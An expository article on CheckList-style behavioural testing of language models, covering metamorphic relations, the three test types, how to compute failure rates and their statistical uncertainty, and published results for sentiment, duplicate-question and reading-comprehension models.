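# Checklist-style behavioural testing of language models and its extension to vision-language models

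## Behavioural testing and where it comes from

Behavioural testing is a way of evaluating a machine-learning model by its answers alone. The tester writes inputs that each call for one particular ability, such as coping with the word "not", decides beforehand what a competent system would answer, and counts how often the model does something else. This takes no access to the model's code or its training data. The idea comes from software engineering. Its best-known form in language research is CheckList, a method and free software package that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Beyond Accuracy*, and researchers have since carried the same tools over to models that handle pictures as well as words. (Elsewhere in the AI literature a "checklist" is a list of yes/no questions that an AI judge answers about a piece of text, which is a different thing.)

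### The models under test

A text classifier takes a text and returns one label from a fixed set. The standard example is a sentiment classifier, which labels a review positive, negative or neutral. Another kind labels two questions from a web forum as duplicates or not. Most classifiers also return a probability for each label, so a tester can see the probabilities change even when the label stays the same.

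Given some text, a generative language model, the kind behind chatbots, computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It can act as a classifier if the prompt asks for a label, but its output is still free text rather than a choice from a fixed set of answers, and the same prompt may produce different text on a second run. According to *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), this can happen even when the model is set to always pick the most probable token, because of details of hardware and implementation.

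A vision-language model takes both images and text as input. Some of these models answer questions about a photograph in words. Others return an image-text matching score, which measures how well a caption fits an image. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, turns the image and the caption into two lists of numbers of the same length, treats them as vectors, and measures how closely their directions match. Other models process the image and caption jointly and return a probability that the two belong together. A single score means little by itself, but a tester can compare the scores of two captions for the same image. For a photograph of a dog on a sofa, "a dog on a sofa" should score higher than "a dog under a sofa". The second caption is a foil, a caption with one deliberate error.

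### Held-out accuracy and what it misses

Developers usually evaluate a classifier by splitting labelled examples into three parts. They train the model on the first, adjust its settings on the second and keep the third back until the end. Held-out accuracy is the share of the third part that the model labels correctly. It is easy to measure and repeat, but it is a good estimate only of how the model would do on more data gathered in the same way from the same place.

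The first weakness of testing on held-out examples is that they share the quirks of the training examples. If the negative reviews in a collection happen to complain about running time, a model can learn to treat any mention of running time as a sign of a negative review, and this will raise its accuracy on the held-out reviews. The accuracy figure then overstates how well the model will do in use.

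The other weakness is that rare kinds of sentence have little effect on overall accuracy. If the test set contains several kinds of sentence, with shares w₁, w₂ and so on, and the model's accuracy on each kind is a₁, a₂ and so on, then overall accuracy is the weighted mean w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … A kind that makes up 1% of the set can lower the total by at most one percentage point, even if the model gets every instance wrong.

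Computing accuracy only on the sentences of interest can still miss a model's failures. Ribeiro and colleagues found an example in BERT and RoBERTa, language models that Google and Facebook had released in 2018 and 2019, after both had been further trained to classify film reviews. BERT's accuracy was 92.7% overall and 91.5% on the 18% of examples that contained a negation. RoBERTa's was 94.8% and 93.9%. These small differences suggested that negation caused little difficulty. Ribeiro and colleagues then generated simple sentences in which the negation decides the answer. On sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", BERT was wrong 84.8% of the time and RoBERTa 7.2%. On sentences like "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great", the error rates were 74.0% and 30.2%.

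The likely explanation is that a real review containing "not" usually contains other words that reveal the verdict, so a model can label it correctly without working out what the "not" applies to. The models had learned from film reviews and the new sentences were about air travel, but this change of subject cannot account for much, since BERT made no errors and RoBERTa almost none (0.2%) on plain sentences about air travel with a clearly positive or negative adjective. The two models also differ widely on the first pattern, although their overall accuracy differs by only about two points.

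### Black boxes, unit tests and the oracle problem

Programmers used behavioural testing, also called black-box testing, long before there were language models. The tester runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with what the program is supposed to do, without looking at the code. A unit test is a small check of this kind on one component. For example, a unit test for a sorting function might supply 3, 1, 2 and check that the function returns 1, 2, 3. If the test fails, the programmer knows which component to inspect.

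Testing software one component at a time is hard to apply to neural networks, because nobody writes a negation component that a tester could run on its own. CheckList instead tests abilities, such as handling negation.

A unit test also requires someone to know the right output. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour. An oracle is easy to write for sorting, but many programs have none that is practical to run. The oracle problem is how to judge the output for a new input when nobody knows what that output should be. For language, the oracle is usually a person who reads and labels the text. Labelling is slow and costs money, and the sentences users type into a deployed system arrive without labels. Generative models make the problem harder because a request such as one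 for a summary has too many acceptable answers to list.

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a way of testing programs without an oracle. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points x and y in a large network. A tester can easily check that the returned route exists, but not that it is the shortest. However, if every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from y to x must equal the shortest distance from x to y. And if the returned route passes through some point v, the shortest distances from x to v and from v to y must add up to the total. A tester can check both relations by running the program again on these new queries, without knowing the true distance. Both checks exposed a planted error in a small worked example.

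### Metamorphic relations

The general form is short. Let f be the function the program computes. A metamorphic relation is a rule that says: whenever two inputs x₁ and x₂ stand in some relation r, the outputs f(x₁) and f(x₂) must stand in some relation s. In symbols,

r(x₁, x₂) ⇒ s(f(x₁), f(x₂)).

The rule can cover more than two inputs, but two are usually enough. The first is the source test case, and the tester makes the second, the follow-up, from it.

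*A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) explains metamorphic testing with the sine function. Suppose a program returns −0.5365 for sin(12). Few people could say whether that is right. But sin(π − x) = sin x for every x, so the tester can also run the program on π − 12 and check whether the two answers agree. Here the input relation r is "x₂ = π − x₁" and the output relation s is equality.

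For example, suppose a program computes sine using the approximation x − x³/6 + x⁵/120, which is accurate near zero but poor further out. For x = 0.1 it returns 0.0998, which is correct. For π − 0.1 it returns about 0.521. The two results should be equal, so at least one is wrong, though the relation alone does not identify which.

Passing such a check is much weaker evidence of correctness than failing it is of a fault. A sine program that returned 0 for every input would satisfy sin(π − x) = sin x. In Barr and colleagues' terms, the check is complete (it accepts all correct behaviour) but not sound (it also accepts some incorrect behaviour). Similarly, a sentiment classifier that labelled everything "positive" would pass any test that only requires the label to stay the same.

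The relation s also does not have to be equality. For example, adding a keyword to a web search should never increase the number of results. Segura and colleagues show Google returning about 4.2 million results for "metamorphic" and 8,380 for "metamorphic testing", which satisfies this relation.

For a language example, let f be a sentiment classifier, r be "x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁" and s be "the labels are the same". If x₁ is "The film was dull from beginning to end" and x₂ is "From beginning to end, the film was dull", the classifier should give both the same label. The test can run without anyone supplying that label.

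Ribeiro and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa models trained to detect duplicate questions. In one test, they lightly reworded a question, for example changing "Can I gain weight from not eating enough?" to begin "Do you think I can", and checked whether the models classified the two versions as duplicates. BERT got this wrong 69.0% of the time and RoBERTa 25.0%, although both had held-out accuracy above 91% and beat the human score on the benchmark. In another test, they swapped the order of the two questions, which should not affect whether they are duplicates. The swap changed BERT's prediction in 4.4% of cases and RoBERTa's in 2.2%.

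The identity for sine is a theorem, but whether two sentences are paraphrases, or close enough for the task, is a person's judgement, and this difference matters for everything built on the idea. Zheng and colleagues give the example that "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent" should get the same sentiment label. That is right when there are three labels to choose from, but it would be wrong for a model that predicts star ratings, and a "failure" there would be the tester's mistake.

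### Forerunners in language research

Language researchers wrote targeted tests long before 2020. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) traces challenge sets, or test suites, back to the 1990s, when they were commonly used to evaluate machine translation. Linguistic phenomena appear in an ordinary benchmark about as often as they do in natural text. To build a challenge set, researchers instead choose the phenomena first, then write or collect enough examples of each. Challenge sets fell out of use for about two decades, perhaps because large-scale statistical scoring displaced them, and returned with neural networks. In 2017, for example, the machine-translation researcher Sennrich gave translation systems pairs of candidate translations, one with a planted error, and checked which one each system rated more probable. A foil test has much the same design,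 with an image in place of the source sentence.

Other forerunners altered existing text. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, swapped two neighbouring letters in every word of four letters or more, leaving the first and last letters in place. One leading German–English system dropped from 34.2 to 3.4 on BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with human translations. People don't make that many typing errors, so the test with misspellings that people had actually made is more informative. It cut the score to 10.7, although its error rate was also high, at about 40% of the words. Paraphrase attacks changed the wording instead of the spelling. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP models*, looked for simple replacement rules that preserve meaning but change a model's predictions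 on many inputs. In their user studies, these rules induced four times as many mistakes as the bugs human experts had discovered. Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, trained a network to rewrite a sentence in a chosen grammatical form, and some of the rewritten sentences fooled existing models. Because these attacks search for failures, the number they find does not estimate how often a model fails on paraphrases in general.

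Name-change tests check whether a model treats people alike. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, found that a toxicity classifier scored "I hate Justin Timberlake" at 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" at 0.69. They then put the names of controversial public figures into real online comments, and the gap between a comment's highest and lowest toxicity scores averaged more than 0.10. They cautioned that "He is like Hitler" and "He is like Gandhi" should get different sentiment scores, so it is safer to expect names to make no difference across many sentences than in any single one.

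Newer models seem to do better on names, judging by *When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026). The study gave eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, short case descriptions that called for a decision, such as whether to interview an applicant. Swapping names and other demographic details changed only 2.2% of decisions on average. Trivial edits to punctuation or a single synonym changed about 5%, so the demographic effect does not stand out from the noise. Restating the same facts more positively or negatively changed 5.0% on average, also no more than the noise, but the effect was well above it in some fields, such as investment decisions, at 20.4%. Without the trivial edits for comparison, a reader could easily have taken the 2.2% for evidence of bias.

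### What CheckList added

By 2020, there were tests for typos, names, paraphrases and many points of grammar, mostly built for one task or one weakness. Someone with a new model had no guide to which tests to run or what was missing. CheckList supplied a single scheme for any language task, in the form of a grid. The rows list capabilities, such as handling negation or understanding the order of events. The columns list three kinds of test, one with known right answers and two that rest on metamorphic relations. For each cell, the tester considers what such a test would look like for the task.

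Ribeiro and colleagues filled in the grid for sentiment, duplicate questions and reading comprehension. Because the method treats the model as a black box, they could also test the paid sentiment services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon. They acknowledged that others had already reported the failures on typos and names, and they meant the method to supplement benchmarks. Much of a test can be reused for another task, but the expected answer may change. For example, replacing one country with another in a tweet to an airline should not change the tweet's sentiment, but replacing "England" with "Turkey" in only one of two duplicate questions about England's population should make them different questions.

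## Three kinds of test and the failure rate

The three columns of CheckList's grid are the minimum functionality test (MFT), the invariance test (INV) and the directional expectation test (DIR). In practice, they differ in how much the tester has to know beforehand. For an MFT, the tester needs the right answer to every case, while for an INV or DIR test, the tester usually only has to judge how two answers should relate.

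### Definitions

Let f(x) be the label that a classifier gives to a text x.

A minimum functionality test is a set of simple labelled examples that check one behaviour, much like a unit test. For each example xᵢ the tester lists the acceptable labels Yᵢ, and the model passes the case if f(xᵢ) is among them. Usually only one label is acceptable, but for "The food is not poor" Ribeiro and colleagues accepted both "positive" and "neutral". When sentences share a pattern, one decision can label hundreds of cases, since any sentence of the form "I love the ___" is positive.

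An invariance test changes a text x into x′ in a way that should not affect the answer, for example by replacing one city with another, so f(x′) should equal f(x). The test needs no labels, so it can run on text collected from users. Ribeiro and colleagues ran their sentiment invariance tests on unlabelled tweets to airlines.

A directional expectation (DIR) test also changes x into x′, but the change should move the answer in a known direction. Let p(x) be the probability that the classifier assigns to "positive". If x is a tweet and x′ is the same tweet with "You are lame." added at the end, we expect p(x′) ≤ p(x). Some DIR tests have a target label instead, such as "not duplicates" after swapping "England" for "Turkey" in one question. The tester then knows the right answer for the altered text, but doesn't need to know it for the original.

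In both INV and DIR tests, the edit defines the input relation r of a metamorphic relation, and the equality or inequality defines the output relation s.

### CheckList's pass rules

Read strictly, the INV definition would fail a model for trivial movements. BERT and RoBERTa had learned sentiment from reviews labelled only positive or negative, so Ribeiro and colleagues counted a probability of "positive" between 1/3 and 2/3 as neutral. An edit that moved this probability from 0.66 to 0.67 would then change the label, although the model had hardly reacted. CheckList therefore allows a tolerance of 0.1:

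- An INV case fails if the predicted label changes and its probability also moves by more than 0.1.
- A sentiment DIR case fails if the score moves in the wrong direction by more than 0.1. After an added insult, this means p(x′) − p(x) > 0.1.

An MFT on labels has no such margin, since the label is either acceptable or not.

Here is one airline tweet taken through all three tests, with invented probabilities and the same cut-offs of 1/3 and 2/3.

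| Test | Text | Expectation | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFT | "The crew on my flight to Denver was kind." | Label is "positive" | 0.72, positive | Pass |
| INV | "The crew on my flight to Cleveland was kind." | Same label as for Denver | 0.58, neutral | Fail: new label, moved by 0.14 |
| DIR | "The crew on my flight to Denver was kind. You are lame." | Probability no higher than 0.72, plus the tolerance | 0.75, positive | Pass: rose by only 0.03 |

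If the Cleveland version had scored 0.64, the label would still have changed to neutral, but the case would have passed because the probability would have moved by only 0.08. Under the INV rule, a much larger fall, from 0.95 to 0.70, would also pass because both scores are positive.

The DIR case in the table passed even though adding an insult slightly raised the tweet's positive score. It would also have passed if the score had not changed, because the rule fails a case only when the score clearly rises. To check that the model responds to the insult, a tester has to write a stricter expectation, such as a fall of at least 0.1.

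### Models that pass without being right

A classifier that labels every text "positive" with the same probability passes every INV test. It also passes DIR tests of the kind in the table, because its score never moves in the wrong direction, and any MFT that contains only positive sentences. It fails an MFT that includes a sentence with a different correct label, or a DIR test whose target label is not "positive".

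The sentiment services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon all passed a minimum functionality test (MFT) made of sentences like "I am a black woman" because they labelled every sentence neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out that this showed only that the services were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests", not that they were fair.

A classifier that swaps "positive" and "negative" also passes INV tests, because it is as consistent as a correct classifier even though it is wrong about every opinion. A DIR test that adds an insult detects the swap if the score moves far enough, because the insult makes the classifier rate the text as more positive.

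A DIR test can also pass when the model is wrong. Suppose a model gives "My bag is lost again" a 0.95 probability of being positive, and 0.80 after the tester adds "You are lame." The case passes because the score fell, as it should, yet the model labelled both complaints positive. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak et al., 2025) describes CheckList as checking whether two outputs are correctly related, not whether an output is correct. This is true of INV and most DIR tests, but a test suite also needs MFTs because they do check whether an output is correct.

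MFTs alone are not enough either, because they cover only sentences that somebody has written and labelled, which tend to be short and clean. Google's service failed no cases in an MFT on names of people and places, but failed 20.8% of the INV cases that switched locations in real tweets.

Using all three types of test on one ability leaves other abilities untested. For example, a program that adds up scores for positive and negative words could pass all three tests on the Denver tweet but mislabel "The food is not poor" as negative.

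### The failure rate

The failure rate of a test is the share of its cases on which the model breaks the stated expectation:

F = (number of failed cases) / (number of cases to which the expectation applies).

The denominator of the failure rate excludes cases where the expectation makes no sense. *CheckList*, the software documentation by Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, explains that a tester's rule can return "does not apply" for a case, and the program then leaves it out of the count.

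The failure rate of an INV or DIR test also depends on what counts as one case. In the software, a case is an original text and all its altered versions. One example in the documentation adds each of three negative remarks to seven short film reviews, which makes seven cases and 21 comparisons. If a case counts as failed when any version fails, making more versions raises the failure rate. For example, if each version has an independent 5% chance of failing, the failure rate is 5% with one version per case and 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, with ten.

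The failure rate measures how often the model fails on cases the tester chose. Users will not send the same mixture of cases, so the rate is not an estimate of how often the model will be wrong in use. BERT, for example, failed far more often on the generated negation sentences than on real reviews that contained a negation.

The failure rate depends on the mix of cases even within a single template, which is a sentence with slots for different words. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a reading-comprehension model sentences such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who the doctor was. When the doctor was a woman and the other person a man, the model picked the wrong person 89.1% of the time. With the sexes reversed, it did so 3.2% of the time. An equal mix would give a failure rate of about 46%, far from the rate for either case.

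For an INV test, the failure rate gives only a lower limit on the error rate. If the edit leaves the right answer unchanged, two correct answers must agree, so every failing pair contains at least one wrong answer. If a share F of the pairs fail, the error rate over the original and altered texts together is at least F/2. For example, a failure rate of 20% means that at least 10% of the answers are wrong. There is no upper limit because the classifier with swapped labels can have an INV failure rate of zero and be wrong every time.

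The choice of templates also has a large effect on the failure rate. Bhatt, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *A Case Study of Efficacy and Challenges in Practical Human-in-Loop Evaluation*, tested a Microsoft system for detecting offensive content. Five people, working independently from the same guidelines, each wrote a set of 18 to 25 templates. The system failed 38.0%, 20.05%, 28.24%, 26.35% and 34.14% of the cases in the five sets. Some of this spread may come from how much weight each writer gave to each ability, which is itself the writer's choice. Each set produced tens of thousands of cases, so if the cases had been independent, chance alone would have moved each rate by well under one percentage point.

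### Why 1,000 cases can count as 16

Cases from one template resemble each other. If a model misreads "I thought the ___ would be awful, but it wasn't" with "plane" in the blank, it will probably misread it with "seat" too. The second case then adds little information. The usual formula for the margin of error assumes independent cases, so it gives much too small a figure.

The correction is simple when k templates each produce m cases, so that n = km. Each case scores 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. If F is the underlying failure rate, a single score has variance F(1 − F). Let ρ be the correlation between the scores of two cases from the same template. It is 0 if the two scores are independent and 1 if all the cases from a template pass or fail together. The correction assumes that scores from different templates are independent.

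The variance of the total number of failures is the sum of the n individual variances and the covariances between cases that share a template. Each case shares its template with m − 1 others, so there are n(m − 1) such covariances, each equal to ρF(1 − F). Adding these up and dividing by n² gives the variance of the measured failure rate:

[F(1 − F)/n] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The first bracket is the variance for independent cases. The second is the design effect. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for cultural values in language models, traces this term to the statistician Kish's work on survey sampling. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent cases that would carry the same information.

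With 5 templates of 200 cases each and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.3 = 60.7. The 1,000 cases therefore give only as much information as about 16 independent ones (1,000/60.7). At a failure rate of 30%, this widens the 95% margin of error from the usual formula's ±3 percentage points to about ±22.

Filling the same templates with more words adds little to the effective sample size, which approaches k/ρ as m grows. For five templates at this correlation, that limit is 16.7, and ten cases per template already give 13.5. Fifty templates with 20 cases each also make 1,000 cases, but their effective sample size is about 149.

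The value of 0.3 is illustrative, and a tester should estimate ρ from the results. The formula also leaves out a second source of dependence. If the same name or adjective fills slots in several templates, cases that share the word may fail together, just as the doctor sentences failed together depending on who was male and who was female.

### Reporting the uncertainty

The amount of uncertainty depends on what the tester wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. NIST's *New Report* summarizes the first as performance on the questions in the test and the second as performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized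 accuracy.

Suppose a developer reruns the same 1,000 cases after every update to a classifier that always gives the same output for the same input. If failures drop from 212 to 180, the new version does better on those cases, and that result needs no margin of error. But if the developer says the new version handles negation better, the claim extends to sentences nobody has tested. The templates are then a sample, and the number of templates limits the precision of the estimate.

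The tester does not have to estimate ρ separately. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which use the observed tendency of related questions to succeed or fail together. (A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, and the usual 95% margin is about twice that.) When all k templates have the same number of cases, Miller's formula reduces almost exactly to

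SE = (1/k) × √[(F₁ − F)² + (F₂ − F)² + … + (Fₖ − F)²],

where F₁ to Fₖ are the failure rates of the individual templates and F is now the measured overall rate. Suppose five templates of 200 cases have failure rates of 0%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. The overall rate is 30%, with a clustered standard error of 12.6 percentage points. Treating the cases as independent gives 1.4 points.

The difference can be large on ordinary benchmarks too. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error about three times the naive one. On RACE-H, another reading test, the clustered error was only 10% larger. Miller also suggests reporting the number of clusters alongside the number of questions. For a CheckList test, that would mean writing "1,000 cases from 5 templates".

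Five templates are too few even for this method. *GYROval* cites a rough minimum of 50 clusters, and puts the false-alarm rate of a nominal 5% test at 8–12% with 11 to 20 clusters. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated small evaluations with known true success rates and also found that clustered intervals were too narrow. The method that worked across sample sizes was a Bayesian model. It gives each cluster its own success rate, scattered around an overall rate, and estimates both the overall rate and the amount of scatter.

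Ordinary intervals also fail when a model passes or fails every case, because the estimated standard error is then zero. For independent cases, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. After no failures in 1,000 independent cases, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0 to 0.4%. With an effective sample size of 16, it would run from 0 to about 19%. The tester cannot estimate ρ from data with no failures to cluster, so has to assume a value or take one from similar tests.

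Comparing two models on the same cases is easier than measuring either one precisely. Suppose a second model has failure rates of 5%, 15%, 30%, 45% and 90% on the five templates above. Its overall rate of 37% is as uncertain as the first model's 30%, but it does worse on every template, by 5 to 10 points. Applying the same formula to these differences gives an average gap of 7 points with a standard error of 1.1. With five templates, that standard error is still an underestimate. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to more than two models.

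The many tests in a full suite also raise the chance of finding a false difference between models. If a tester compares two equally good models on 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Python library *evalci* (2026) corrects for multiple comparisons across every pair of models and, optionally, every subset of a benchmark, including subsets the user might not have reported.

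### Choosing a threshold

A tester has to decide how far a score may move before a case fails and how high a failure rate is acceptable.

CheckList's tolerance of 0.1 for changes in probability is a convention, and it affects models differently. If a model nearly always gives probabilities close to 0 or 1, almost every change of label exceeds the tolerance. A model with less extreme probabilities can change labels just as often and still pass, because its probabilities move less. Reporting the failure rate at several tolerances, including zero, shows how much the result depends on this choice. The effect of trivial edits, such as adding a comma, can also serve as a baseline, as in Basu and Chakraborty's study of names.

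The acceptable failure rate depends on how much harm a failure would cause. A 2% rate might be tolerable for a minor bug but unacceptable for a severe one. In one of their user studies, Ribeiro and colleagues had participants rate each failure they found from 1 (not a bug) to 5 (a bug that no model in production should have).

A pass mark also applies only to the test set it was chosen for. With a limit of 25%, Bhatt and colleagues' model would have passed one of the five template sets and failed the other four. *Multilingual CheckList* (2022) makes the related point that test suites can only be compared with each other, and that a suite that finds fewer bugs may still be preferable if its cases are more varied.

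It is safer to set the maximum acceptable failure rate before running the test and to require the upper end of the confidence interval, not just the measured rate, to fall below it. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is under 1%, a tester needs about 300 independent cases with no failures. If the correlation ρ between cases from the same template is 0.3, k templates give an effective sample size of at most k/0.3, so the test would need at least 90 templates, however many words go into each slot.

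## Capabilities: what the tests claim to check

A developer who runs a CheckList suite gets a failure rate for each set of sentences, but usually wants to know something more general, such as whether the model can handle negation. Whether the failure rate justifies that broader conclusion depends on the test, though CheckList's grid makes the inference look easy by listing every set of sentences under a capability.

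### The ten capabilities

Ribeiro and colleagues advise testers to consider at least ten capabilities. The examples below come from their tests for sentiment, duplicate questions and reading comprehension (finding the answer to a question in a short passage).

| Capability | What it covers | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Words that matter for the task | "Is John a teacher?" / "Is John an accredited teacher?" | Not duplicates |
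| Taxonomy | Synonyms, opposites, categories | "How can I become more vocal?" / "How can I become more outspoken?" | Duplicates |
| Robustness | Typos and irrelevant additions | "thanks" becomes "thakns" in a tweet | Same sentiment |
| Named entities | People, places, organisations | "San Jose" becomes "Denver" in a tweet | Same sentiment |
| Fairness | Equal treatment of social groups | "I am a black woman." | Neutral |
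| Temporal order | What came before what | "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | Positive |
| Negation | "Not" and its relatives | "This aircraft is not private." | Neutral |
| Coreference | Whom a pronoun refers to | "Victoria and Alex are friends. Her mom is an agent." Whose mom? | Victoria's |
| Semantic roles | Who does what to whom | "Does Anna love Benjamin?" / "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" | Duplicates |
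| Logic | Consistency between answers | Question A duplicates B, and A duplicates C | B duplicates C |

The list mixes features of language, such as negation and coreference, with qualities that a developer wants in any system, such as robustness and fairness. The capabilities also overlap. Ribeiro and colleagues put the pair "How can I become a positive person?" and "How can I become a person who is not negative?" under negation, but a model also has to treat "positive" and "negative" as opposites, which belongs to taxonomy.

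They offer the list as a starting point, and other researchers have divided language differently. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) arranges 17 tests mainly by level of language, from spelling through grammar and meaning to dialect. One test covers five types of negation, including those in "seldom afraid" and "not unafraid".

### What the tests found in 2020

Ribeiro and colleagues tested sentiment analysis on the paid services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and on BERT and RoBERTa. The results are from November 2019, and a repeat in April 2020 gave similar results. The table shows failure rates in percent. Ribeiro and colleagues chose to publish these results because the failure rates were high, so they do not show how the systems did on average.

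| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly positive or negative sentences | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Plainly neutral sentences | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |
| Random web addresses or user names added | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| Opinion that has changed over time | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
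| "This aircraft is not private." | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |
| Negation at the end of the sentence | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Author disagrees with other people | 45.4 | 62.4 | 68.0 | 38.8 | 30.0 |
| "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." | 96.8 | 90.8 | 81.6 | 55.4 | 54.8 |

The commercial services failed 90–100% of cases in which the negation came at the end, as in "I thought I would dislike that plane, but I didn't", even though either "positive" or "neutral" counted as correct. They failed 98–100% of cases in which neutral words separated the negation from the adjective. BERT and RoBERTa did better than the services on almost all tests except those where the correct answer was neutral. This surprised Ribeiro and colleagues, because the companies advertised their services for social media, while the two research models were trained on film reviews.

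When identifying duplicate questions, both research models missed distinctions that most readers would find obvious, despite their high benchmark scores. RoBERTa failed 78.0% of cases in which one question had an extra word that changed its meaning, such as "accredited". When the only difference was "he would reject her" versus "she would reject him", BERT failed 79.0% of cases and RoBERTa 96.6%. Changing the name of a person or place in one question should have made the pair non-duplicates, but BERT failed 35.1% of these cases and RoBERTa 30.1%.

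The only reading comprehension model tested, BERT-large, scored 93.2 out of 100 on the standard benchmark for overlap with the right answers. It failed only 11.6% of cases when a typo appeared in the question. But it failed every case in several simple tests, including one with passages like "Aaron is an editor. Mark is an actor." and the question "Who is not an actor?" BERT-large answered "Mark", as if the word "not" were missing. A model that guessed between the two names would get some of these cases right, so failing all of them suggests that BERT-large consistently applied a wrong rule.

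In the doctor sentences described earlier, which come from the same suite, BERT-large made mistakes mainly when the doctor was a woman. When "secretary" replaced "doctor", the pattern reversed, and the model wrongly picked the man in 4.0% of cases and the woman in 60.5%. The most likely explanation is that it had absorbed a stereotype about who does which job, since simply favouring men's names would not produce this reversal.

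### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the original suites on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest study is *Functionality learning through specification instructions* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2023), which ran all three suites on several language models, including GPT-3.5 and Google's Flan-T5 family. For each suite, it reported a combined score G, the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on an ordinary benchmark and its average pass rate across the suite's tests. The pass rate must therefore be at least G/(2 − G), its value if the benchmark accuracy were perfect.

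Flan-T5-XL, with 3 billion parameters, had combined scores of 90.8 on sentiment, 87.9 on duplicate questions and 89.0 on reading comprehension, which imply average pass rates of at least 83%, 78% and 80%. *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2023) gives both the combined score and the benchmark accuracy for BERT, which imply pass rates of about 61%, 63% and 56%. The suites had become easier for models by 2023, but they were not trivial.

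GPT-3.5 did better still on sentiment, at 93.1, but scored only 14.4 on reading comprehension. Much of the low score is probably due to answer format, because the scoring required an exact match with the expected words and a chat model tends to answer in a full sentence. The score rose to 64.2 when the prompt included worked examples.

Later studies kept the idea of capabilities and wrote new test cases. Racharak et al. edited 50 chat messages and 50 yes/no questions by hand and gave them to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the prompt included background information but no worked examples, both models answered 94% of the original questions correctly. On the negated versions, GPT-4o passed 84% and Gemini 64%. With 50 questions, Gemini's 64% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, but its 30-point drop from the original questions is too large to put down to chance.

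*FLUKE* covers the most recent models of any of these studies, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, as well as BERT and several others. Otmakhova and colleagues had GPT-4o make small edits to existing test items. For four of the six tasks, paid annotators then checked that each edit was fluent and labelled the new text without seeing the old label. The researchers measured the share of items on which a model went from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, after the edit. Overall, models were more sensitive to fluent edits, especially negation, than to jumbled letters. Larger models were more robust only to surface changes such as spelling. On some tasks, models that reason at length before answering were less robust than those that do not.

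Other work also finds that failures persist. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) found an average failure rate of 18% over 36 metamorphic relations. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites an audit by Elkins and Chun in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the prompt used a simple negation and 100% of the time when it used a compound one. Models improved quickly during 2026, so these figures may already be too high for the best models.

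### Does the list help testers?

Ribeiro and colleagues ran two studies of people using CheckList. In the first, they spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment service. The team had already tested its product on public benchmarks and its own test sets, including one for negation, and it added new examples whenever customers reported bugs.

The team thought of about 30 tests and had time to build about 20. Some covered things that Ribeiro and colleagues had not considered, such as sentiment inside hashtags ("#IHateYou"), implied negation ("I wish it was good") and complaints that depend on what a customer expects, like a room without air conditioning. The team found many previously unknown bugs and said it would adopt the method. However, CheckList's creators were present and helped write the tests. There was also no comparison group, and five hours of any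 organised bug-hunting might have found some bugs.

In the second study, eighteen people with at least intermediate experience in language technology spent two hours, including instructions, testing BERT on detecting duplicate questions. Six worked unaided as a comparison group, six received short descriptions of the capabilities, and six received those descriptions plus CheckList's template tools. All of them wrote only minimum functionality tests. A failure counted as a bug if the person who found it rated its severity at least 3 out of 5.

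| Average per person | Unaided | Capability list | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
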